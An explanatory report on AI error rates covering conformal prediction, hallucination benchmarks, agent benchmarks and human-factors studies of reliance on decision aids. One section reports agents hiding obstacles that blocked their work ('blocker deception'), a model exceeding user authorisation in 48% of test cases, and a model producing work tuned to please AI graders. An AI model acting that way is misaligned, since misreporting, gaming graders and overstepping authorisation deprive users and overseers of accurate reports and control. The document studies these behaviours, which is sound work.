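Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use past cases to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. It can be used to remove claims from an answer until those that remain are probably all true. Suppose a user has 200 past answers in which experts have graded every claim, and a program that gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the user finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. The user then sorts the 200 cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the 181st, because 90% of 201, rounded up, is 181. If the user deletes every claim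 in a new answer that scores below this cutoff, the probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about the model or the scores, but the new question must come from the same source as the old ones. Updating the model or a change in what users ask can invalidate the guarantee. Online versions of the method avoid this problem by adjusting the cutoff as results arrive, but they guarantee only the average error rate over time. They usually require checking whether every answer was correct. Selective Strong Verification uses a similar adjustment but can work when the strong check examines only some answers.

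Strict targets again require a lot of data. For a guarantee of 99.9%, the user needs at least 999 graded answers. With fewer, no cutoff is high enough, so the method deletes everything. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires for the same rate, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the sets of graded answers the user might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a cutoff that is too low.

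Unlike Selective Strong Verification, this method limits the share of delivered answers that contain an error, which is close to what a user needs. However, an answer with every claim deleted counts as error-free. If the method empties 30 of 100 answers and 10 of the other 70 contain a false claim, it meets a target of 90% error-free answers, but 14% of the non-empty answers are wrong. Deletion can also remove something the reader needed, such as a warning about a drug interaction, and this doesn't count as an error under the guarantee.

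## Benchmarks: how often current models are wrong

Few users can grade thousands of answers themselves, so most rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks for comparing models. In late 2026 the best model fails about 2% of one set of very hard mathematics problems. When leading models answer difficult factual questions from memory rather than decline, between 4% and about 20% of their answers are wrong. On a demanding test of professional programming, about half of the best model's work is not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

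The "hallucination rate" that testers publish differs from the share of answers that are wrong, so the factual figures need converting before anyone can compare them with a break-even rate.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions on subjects such as business, law, health, software and science. Models must answer from memory and may decline. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partly or declined.

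Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15. Its hallucination rate is 15/30, or 50%. But it is wrong on only 15% of all questions, and on 18% of those it answers (15 of 85). In general, if a is the accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that the model gets wrong is

h(1 − a),

and the share of its answers that are wrong is

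h(1 − a) / [a + h(1 − a)].

The second formula counts partly right answers as declined, so its result is slightly too high if there are many of them.

The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives an older model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. Taking the 88% as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, the model was wrong on 40% of all questions and 43% of those it answered.

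The table converts the latest rates for four models. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | At least 68% | 59% | At most 19% | At most 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
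| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The figures for the two Google models come directly from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that article gives the hallucination rate and a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these imply an accuracy of about 65%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis says only that it ranks second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 68%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy should be at least about that. If its accuracy is instead 75%, it is wrong on 15% of all questions and 16% of those it answers.

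Among the answers a user would receive, GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate is at most about five times Gemini 4 Argon's. The published rates differ by a factor of about 15 because Argon gets its low rate by declining about half the questions, including some that the other models answer correctly.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a declined question. If a wrong answer is less than about 1.6 times as bad, Claude Opus 5.5 is the best of the three models whose accuracy is known. Gemini 4 Carbon is best when the ratio is between 1.6 and 4.9, and Argon is best above that. For a student preparing for a quiz, the ratio might be below 1.6. For a pharmacist, who can look up a declined question in two minutes but might injure a patient with a wrong answer, it is far above 4.9.

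### Versions and effort settings

The rates in the table come from version 1.1 of the test, which replaced version 1 in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised ones that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Models' net scores fell by 2 points on average.

For some models the change made a much larger difference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, used version 1 and reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, which means that 13% of its answers were wrong. A month later, on version 1.1 and at the same effort setting, about 4% were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Argon's improvement is too large to be chance, because with 3,000 questions its share of wrong answers should vary by less than a percentage point. Unless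 Google changed the model between the two tests, replacing some of the questions cut its error rate by two-thirds. A user whose questions differ from both sets could see the error rate rise or fall by a similar amount.

Comparisons within one version of a benchmark are safer. On version 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

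Effort settings matter a lot for difficult work. On the firm's overall index of nine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at ten times the cost per task. The highest settings add little to recall. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest, while Claude Opus 5.5 does no better at its highest setting than at its second-highest. One would expect this if longer reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned. Most published results use the highest setting, so an employee whose company has chosen a cheaper one may see more errors than those results show, especially in long tasks.

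### Why scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

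Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism when it launched AA-Omniscience, though it distinguished facts from tasks such as writing new software, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for the year of a court decision can't test the answer that way.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target in the instructions of each benchmark. The model learns before answering that it should respond only if it is more than t confident, that a right answer earns one point, that declining earns nothing and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

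c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. An honest estimate of its own confidence therefore gives the model its best score.

With t = 0.9, each error loses 9 points. A model that is 95% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score is zero. At 80%, it is −1, so the model should decline to answer, even though it would be right four times out of five.

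Applying different penalties to the October results changes which model wins. The scores below are per 100 questions.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence target | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 90% | −91 | 16 | 29 |

The last row is somewhat unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, because the prompts didn't mention a 90% target. Stating the target is an essential part of the proposal, and a model might have declined more often if the prompt had included the penalty. But most people don't state a target when they ask a chatbot a question, so the row gives a fair idea of what a careful user would get by default.

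Users can work out from their own costs how sure a model should be before it answers. In the earlier example, where passing a case to a person costs $5 and an error costs $100, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points. Few developers have a reason to aim that high. Even the overall index from Artificial Analysis, which penalises hallucination, gives accuracy twice as much weight as hallucination. At Gemini 4 Carbon's current scores, an extra guess would raise its index score whenever the model was more than about 58% sure.

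The method is hard to use at very strict targets. A lawyer who could tolerate one false citation in 1,000 might set t at 99.9%, where each error loses 999 points. A model with exactly that error rate would make about three errors in 3,000 questions. One error more or fewer would change its score by as much as 1,000 right answers would, so luck would largely decide the ranking. The scoring rule gives models a better incentive, but testers still need the thousands of graded cases that the rule of three requires.

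### Answers from documents and the web

In much everyday use of AI, the user supplies a document or the model searches the web, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's memory. There is some reason to expect fewer errors then. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 58% of the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. Supplying the facts should help with knowledge questions, but it also allows new errors, since a model can misread a table, miss an exclusion in a footnote or rely on an unreliable website.

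GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests how well models work from long professional documents. It uses 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages and 1,275 criteria written by experts. A response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a pass rate of 33.2%, which means it missed at least one criterion on about two thirds of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

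That two-thirds failure rate sounds much worse than the recall results, but it counts whole tasks, and one missed criterion is enough to fail a task. If there is one task per PDF, each has about 13 criteria. A model that missed 8% of criteria, independently of one another, would pass about a third of the tasks. If the misses cluster in the hardest documents, the model must miss more than 8% of criteria to get the same pass rate. The failures also include omissions and poor reasoning, so two-thirds is not the rate at which the model contradicts the document or makes something up. Hagar and colleagues' newsroom study measured something closer to that and found hallucinations in 30% of responses, but it used tools from mid-2025.

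The available figures for web search also come from older models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of a Google paper, reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools helped. In *HalluHard*, which uses deliberately difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and code, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. OpenAI's figure for o3 with browsing on real ChatGPT traffic was much lower, at 12.7% of claims. Newer tests are needed to measure how much search helps today's models and how many errors remain.

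Search should help most with models that decline to answer when they lack the information. Gemini 4 Argon declines about half the questions in AA-Omniscience, and a system built on it could look those up. If a model guesses instead, nothing shows which answers need a search, so the system would have to search for every answer or accept the guesses.

### Delegated work

People increasingly give AI agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or preparing an analysis, and testers grade the finished work. The table gives the best scores Artificial Analysis reported on 27 October 2026. A day later, Artificial Analysis ranked the newly tested Gemini 4 Carbon first on AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench-Science.

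| Benchmark | Work | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine tasks in simulated business software | Share of objectives completed without breaking a rule | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | Tasks that pass every test | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Changes a maintainer would merge | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

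FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, comes closest to measuring whether someone could accept a model's work as it stands. It has 132 tasks in real software projects, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models were close behind the leader at 42%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. With so few tasks, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, but even the best models produce an unacceptable change about half the time.

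These agents can still be useful with a failure rate of 50%, because a maintainer reviews each change before merging it, so a bad one wastes some review time and seldom reaches users. By the break-even formula, the failure rate is far too high to rely on the code without checking it, but checking still takes much less work than writing all the code by hand. A small business owner who asks an agent for a program and can't read code has no maintainer to catch the failures.

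Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

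These scores give partial credit, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% does not imply a 35% error rate. Every model had a 100% failure rate when judged by whether Epoch could have used its work without improving it. Hong also found that in research tasks the models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem for anyone who plans to have a model check its own work.

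### Whether agents report their failures

A user who doesn't check an agent's work depends on the agent to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, make it much less common, so the rate depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

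Suppose an agent analyses 100 sets of accounts and, in 10 of them, cannot open one of the files. It reports the problem in 7 cases and omits it in 3. A user who reads only the reports will redo the 7 analyses and rely on the other 3 without knowing they are incomplete. Those 3 add to the residual error rate, while the 7 only take time to redo. A benchmark that counts all 10 as failures would not separate the two groups.

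An upgrade can also increase omissions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Its score on the firm's overall index still rose by 2 points.

Agents may also exceed the limits of a task to finish it. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond what the user has authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3% by the rule of three, which is a lot for an agent that works all day.

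The writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns against trusting such scores too far. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results from GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. GDPx includes a score for alignment, which covers behaviour such as asking permission before acting and keeping personal data private. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best of 9.3%. Yet Mowshowitz considers the model "pretty misaligned", because it often misunderstands what users want and is good at producing work that an AI grader will like. If he is right, benchmarks with AI graders will underestimate how often its work is wrong. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, though, while the SemiAnalysis figures come from a defined set of tasks.

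### Why ordinary requests may go better

Benchmark designers want to tell the best models apart, so they remove questions that every model can answer. This makes the measured error rate higher than it would be on a mix that includes easier questions, as daily work does. CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, began with 70 research-level questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 28% of those wrong. If it can also solve the 30 dropped questions, its error rate on all 70 is 16%.

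Suppose 1 in 20 of an office's questions is as difficult as those in AA-Omniscience, and the model gets all the others right. Claude Opus 5.5 would then get about 0.9% of all questions wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon about 0.2% and Gemini 4 Argon about 0.1%. These rates are low enough for many tasks, and Argon's is close to the break-even rate for court citations. But it is generous to assume that a model never gets an easy question wrong, and if a quarter of the questions were difficult, all three rates would be five times as high.

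On some kinds of task, models now make few errors even on hard questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its error rate there is lower than any leading model's on plain factual questions, so a user cannot judge how likely an answer is to be wrong by how hard the question would be for a person.

Training on the test questions makes models look better than they are. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence against inflated scores than it seems, because the firm had chosen the public questions so that both sets would give similar results. Keeping questions private is better protection, and questions that are private or have withheld answers now account for 60% of the firm's overall index.

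Benchmarks also rarely measure how much harm an error would do. AA-Omniscience deducts the same amount for a wrong date in art history as for a wrong fact about a drug. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark with 120 tasks, is a partial exception. Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against its source documents and gives no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule separates serious errors from trivial ones but treats all serious errors alike, whether they would cost a client $1,000 or make the client lose a lawsuit.

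A pharmacy can check whether a model's errors mostly concern opening hours or dosages by having someone grade how serious each error is in the model's answers to a sample of the pharmacy's own questions. Grading the errors takes little extra work once that person has found them.

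## Experiments with imperfect decision aids

Benchmarks measure how often a model is wrong when it works alone, but in many jobs a person sees the answer and can overrule it. Psychologists studied this arrangement long before chatbots, using decision aids, systems that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Examples include a cockpit warning of other aircraft and a program that flags suspicious luggage. The best-known result is that an aid starts to help once it is right about 65% to 70% of the time. That threshold allows far more errors than a break-even error rate of 0.1%, but the people in these experiments could always look at the evidence for themselves.

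### The search for a crossover

In 2007 the psychologists Wickens and Dixon gathered experiments that compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the FAA, describes their method and counts 35 comparisons from 16 studies. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored 2 or −2, where a study had tested several versions of an aid and one also stood out from the others. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%.

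Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They kept nine of the 16 studies, added three others and ended up with 34 comparisons. Instead of scores they used effect sizes, which divide the difference in average performance by the standard deviation, so that a large improvement counts for more than a barely significant one. Their line was

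effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. It predicts that an aid with a reliability of 60% makes performance worse by about 0.4 standard deviations and that one with a reliability of 95% improves it by about 2.1. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

The 95% interval for this crossover is wide, from 39% to 72%, because aids with similar reliability had very different effects. An aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance in a visual search task by about three standard deviations, while one that was right 80% of the time made performance slightly worse in a simulated drone flight. All the harmful results came from two studies by the same research group, and without those studies there would be no crossover to calculate.

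In both studies, people flew a simulated aircraft or drone while doing other tasks. In the experiments where people had only one task, the aid helped on every measure. With so few studies, this difference could be a coincidence, but an unreliable aid could plausibly do the most harm to people too busy to check it.

The kind of error matters too. One of the two studies tested two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The first caught every failure but raised false alarms in 80% of normal cases, and it lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. The second never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of failures, and its effects ranged from clear harm to a slight benefit. But false alarms are not always the worse error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic alert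 that was right 75% of the time. The pilots spotted conflicts and steered better when the alert produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each.

A crossover at 65% or 70% does not justify relying on an aid without checking it. Wickens and Dixon included a study only if people could still see all the raw data, and Rein and colleagues kept that rule. Both analyses compare people with an aid to people without one. Suppose a luggage screener gets 70% of bags right alone, and 73% with the help of a program that is right 65% of the time. The program helps, but a screener who accepted its every verdict without looking at the X-rays would get 35% of bags wrong.

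Measured reliability also depends on which cases the tester counts. In one of the experiments, an aid was right 95% of the time but found only 40% of the targets. Targets were so rare that an aid that never raised an alarm would have scored about the same. Rein and colleagues had this difficulty with the aircraft program, which scored above the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored and below it if they counted none. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them.

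### How checking changes as aids improve

Most of these studies recorded how well people performed, not whether they checked the aid. The doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combines 22 studies that did record how people responded to the aid. In a typical experiment, people steer a cursor with a joystick while an alarm system monitors for threats. They can look at another display to see whether an alarm is real, but this takes their attention off the steering.

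People checked less as the aid improved. For every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. For the same rise in how often the system's silence was correct, the changes were about 9 points in each direction. Following without checking became more common than checking once about 70% of alarms were real, or once silence was correct about 60% of the time. The checking figures are less certain than the following figures because they come from only three papers for alarms and two for silence.

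Schuler observes that these switching points are close to the crossover found by Wickens and Dixon, but Schuler's suggestion that people check about as much as they should doesn't follow from this. The crossover marks where an aid becomes better than nothing, while the right time to stop checking depends on how much a person loses by checking and how much they lose by making an error. When 70% of alarms are real, a person who follows them all without checking is wrong three times in ten. That may be sensible in a laboratory, where an error loses a few points and checking loses points on the steering task. In Schuler's experiments, people knowingly gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to steer better. But the break-even error rate for converting a cake recipe was only about 3%, so anyone who used the same threshold there would stop checking much too early.

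People also respond differently when they can't check. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When participants couldn't verify an alarm, most either followed or ignored at least 90% of them. When they had access to the underlying data, these extreme responses mostly disappeared, except with the worst systems.

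Trusting only some answers helps only when something distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones. Otherwise, a fixed policy, such as following every alarm, can be best. Some people instead match their behaviour to the odds, following about 70% of alarms when 70% are real. If they choose which ones at random, they are right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases, whereas following every alarm would make them right in 70%.

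### Do people know how reliable an aid is?

*Sensitivity* and *calibration* are separate skills in judging an aid. People are sensitive if their estimates of its reliability rise when it improves, and calibrated if those estimates are close to the truth. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how both vary with experience of the aid and with how noticeable its errors are. The studies in Schuler's meta-analysis show sensitivity, since people checked less when aids were better, but deciding when to stop checking requires calibration. Someone who thinks a 99% reliable aid is 90% reliable and a 90% reliable one is 80% reliable has ranked them correctly but overestimated the better aid's error rate tenfold.

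How much people depend on an aid may also vary with how obvious its errors are, according to research that Wickens and Colcombe cite. A pharmacist can spot an invented drug interaction more easily than the omission of a real one, because the omission leaves nothing on the page to question.

People may also fail to notice when an aid gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Even someone who learned of every error would often miss a 5-point loss over 100 cases. Suppose this person uses an aid that starts at 90% reliability and raises the alarm if it makes 16 or more errors in 100 cases. They would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. They would detect a fall to 80%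 reliability about 87% of the time, but a fall to 85% only about 43% of the time. People who rarely check learn of fewer errors, so they will be worse at detecting a decline.

Telling people the error rate had mixed results in the experiments Schuler reviews. People using an aid to tell friend from enemy relied on it more appropriately when they knew how often its warnings were right. But in a flight simulation, telling people how often the aid detected real problems and how often it correctly stayed silent brought no improvement. A likely reason is that these rates don't directly give the chance that a particular alarm is real. Suppose a system detects 90% of threats and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and 10 cases in 1,000 are threats. It will flag 9 threats and 99 safe cases, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

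Even experts find this conversion hard. In another experiment that Schuler describes, 48 doctors had to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They got the right answer in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. Developers will probably help users more by publishing an error rate as "3 of every 100 answers you receive will be wrong" than by publishing a hallucination rate that users have to convert.

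### When errors become rare

Most aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than a good language model is on routine questions. Evidence about accurate aids is scarcer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants used a simulated facial recognition system that was about as accurate as modern systems and made only two errors in each condition. When the system was wrong, most participants failed to correct it.

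Participants gave an answer before seeing the system's verdict and another one afterwards. On the cases the system got wrong, many had been right at first, but their accuracy fell by 31% between the two answers when they had plenty of time, and by about 45% under medium or high time pressure. If 80% had been right at first, a fall of 45% would leave 44% right. The differences between the time limits were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors per condition. Still, the experiment suggests that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects people from its errors.

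People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner after many pictures without a tool.

If the same happens when people check AI answers, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a reviewer with the catch rate from the one-in-ten condition finds 84 of them and misses 16. A better model gets only 10 wrong, of which the reviewer finds 7 and misses 3. The model's errors fall by 90%, but the errors the reviewer misses fall by only about 81%. If the catch rate instead fell from 95% to 40%, the reviewer would miss more errors with the better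 model, 6 rather than 5.

A lower catch rate also raises the break-even error rate. In the earlier example of a $2 check and a $500 error, the break-even rate would rise from 0.5% to 1% if the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%. An institution with an error rate of 0.9% could therefore be right to stop checking only because its reviewers had become inattentive. It should first find out whether it can improve the checks.

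A lucky run of correct answers can make people inattentive from the start. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has an 82% chance of getting its first 20 answers right, and a 37% chance for its first 100. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites research in which people who had seen a system make errors during training later verified more of its output. Many new users of a good model see no errors at first, and those who don't check its answers will miss any errors that would have warned them.

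An employer can show new staff examples of the model's mistakes before they start, and can mix deliberate errors into the work they review, much as airport security adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors break up long runs of right answers, but they make catch rates harder to measure. A reviewer who finds 90% of errors when one answer in ten is wrong may find far fewer when one in a thousand is wrong. A test therefore probably overstates the catch rate unless errors are about as rare in the test as in the work itself.

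### People and AI together

If reviewers miss errors and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, the AI might do better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The gain over people alone resembles what Wickens and Dixon measured. Someone deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs to compare the combination with AI alone.

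The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the studies in the meta-analysis shows both patterns with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
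|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, they changed at least four right answers per 100 to wrong ones and lowered accuracy overall. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review helps least where the AI has become better than the reviewer. The AI systems in these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier. Today's models are better than people at more tasks, so more kinds of work probably now resemble the hotel reviews.

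Reviewers can lower accuracy by trusting the AI too little as well as too much. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) tested people with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. Even with good aids, people typically fall well short of the best possible use of the information. Their habit of discounting the aid's advice hurt their performance least when the aid was poor, because a weak aid deserves little weight anyway. McCarley (2020) tested an aid that indicated how certain it was and would be right about 93% of the time if targets were present in half the cases. People still used its advice much less effectively than pairs of people used each other's judgement.

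Even so, checking can still be useful once AI is better than people. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has only their own opinion to set against the AI's, but a lawyer who looks up a citation in a database can discover that the case doesn't exist without knowing more law than the AI. Checking can also be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, as when a reviewer makes four trivial answers wrong but stops one fatal dose.

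The type of task matters too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, but this gain was not statistically significant and came from only 34 of the 370 results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

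In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these results are too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the person and the AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the stronger of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse in the other conditions. Both figures are compatible with no effect, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

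The evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers. In those studies, the combination was 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it, although the true effect with feedback could still be zero. An explanation may make an answer more convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, and feedback would let people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies could explain the results.

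People who rely on answers without checking them get very little feedback. A wrong figure in a report may come to light months later, if at all, and by then nobody remembers how convincing it looked. If Berger and colleagues are right, audit sampling also teaches staff who see the results which answers to doubt.

### From reliance data to a threshold

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to calculate how accurate an AI must be, given how readily people follow it. The model has two steps. It predicts reliance, the share of the AI's recommendations that a nurse follows, and then multiplies this by the AI's error rate:

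reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

error = reliance × (1 − A)

Here A is the AI's accuracy, E is the nurse's experience in years divided by 10, and C is the complexity of the task, from 0 for simple to 1 for complex. For a novice on a complex task, E is 0 and C is 1, so reliance is 0.671 + 0.301A. If the AI is right 89.4% of the time, the novice follows 94% of its recommendations, and 94% of 10.6% gives an error rate just under 10%. Other users and targets have these thresholds:

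| User and task | AI accuracy for errors below 5% | Below 10% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| 10 years' experience, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| 10 years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The data behind these numbers come from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople, recruited online, predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. No nurses took part. Tajima used the data to estimate the starting level of reliance and how much it rises with accuracy. The other four coefficients are assumptions informed by earlier research on expertise and workload. The experiments measured reliance mostly by how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's, which includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it.

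The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the nurse's own errors. A nurse who ignored every recommendation would have a reliance of zero and therefore an error rate of zero, even if their judgement were poor. Experienced nurses get lower thresholds only because the model assumes they follow the AI less often and are always right when they overrule it.

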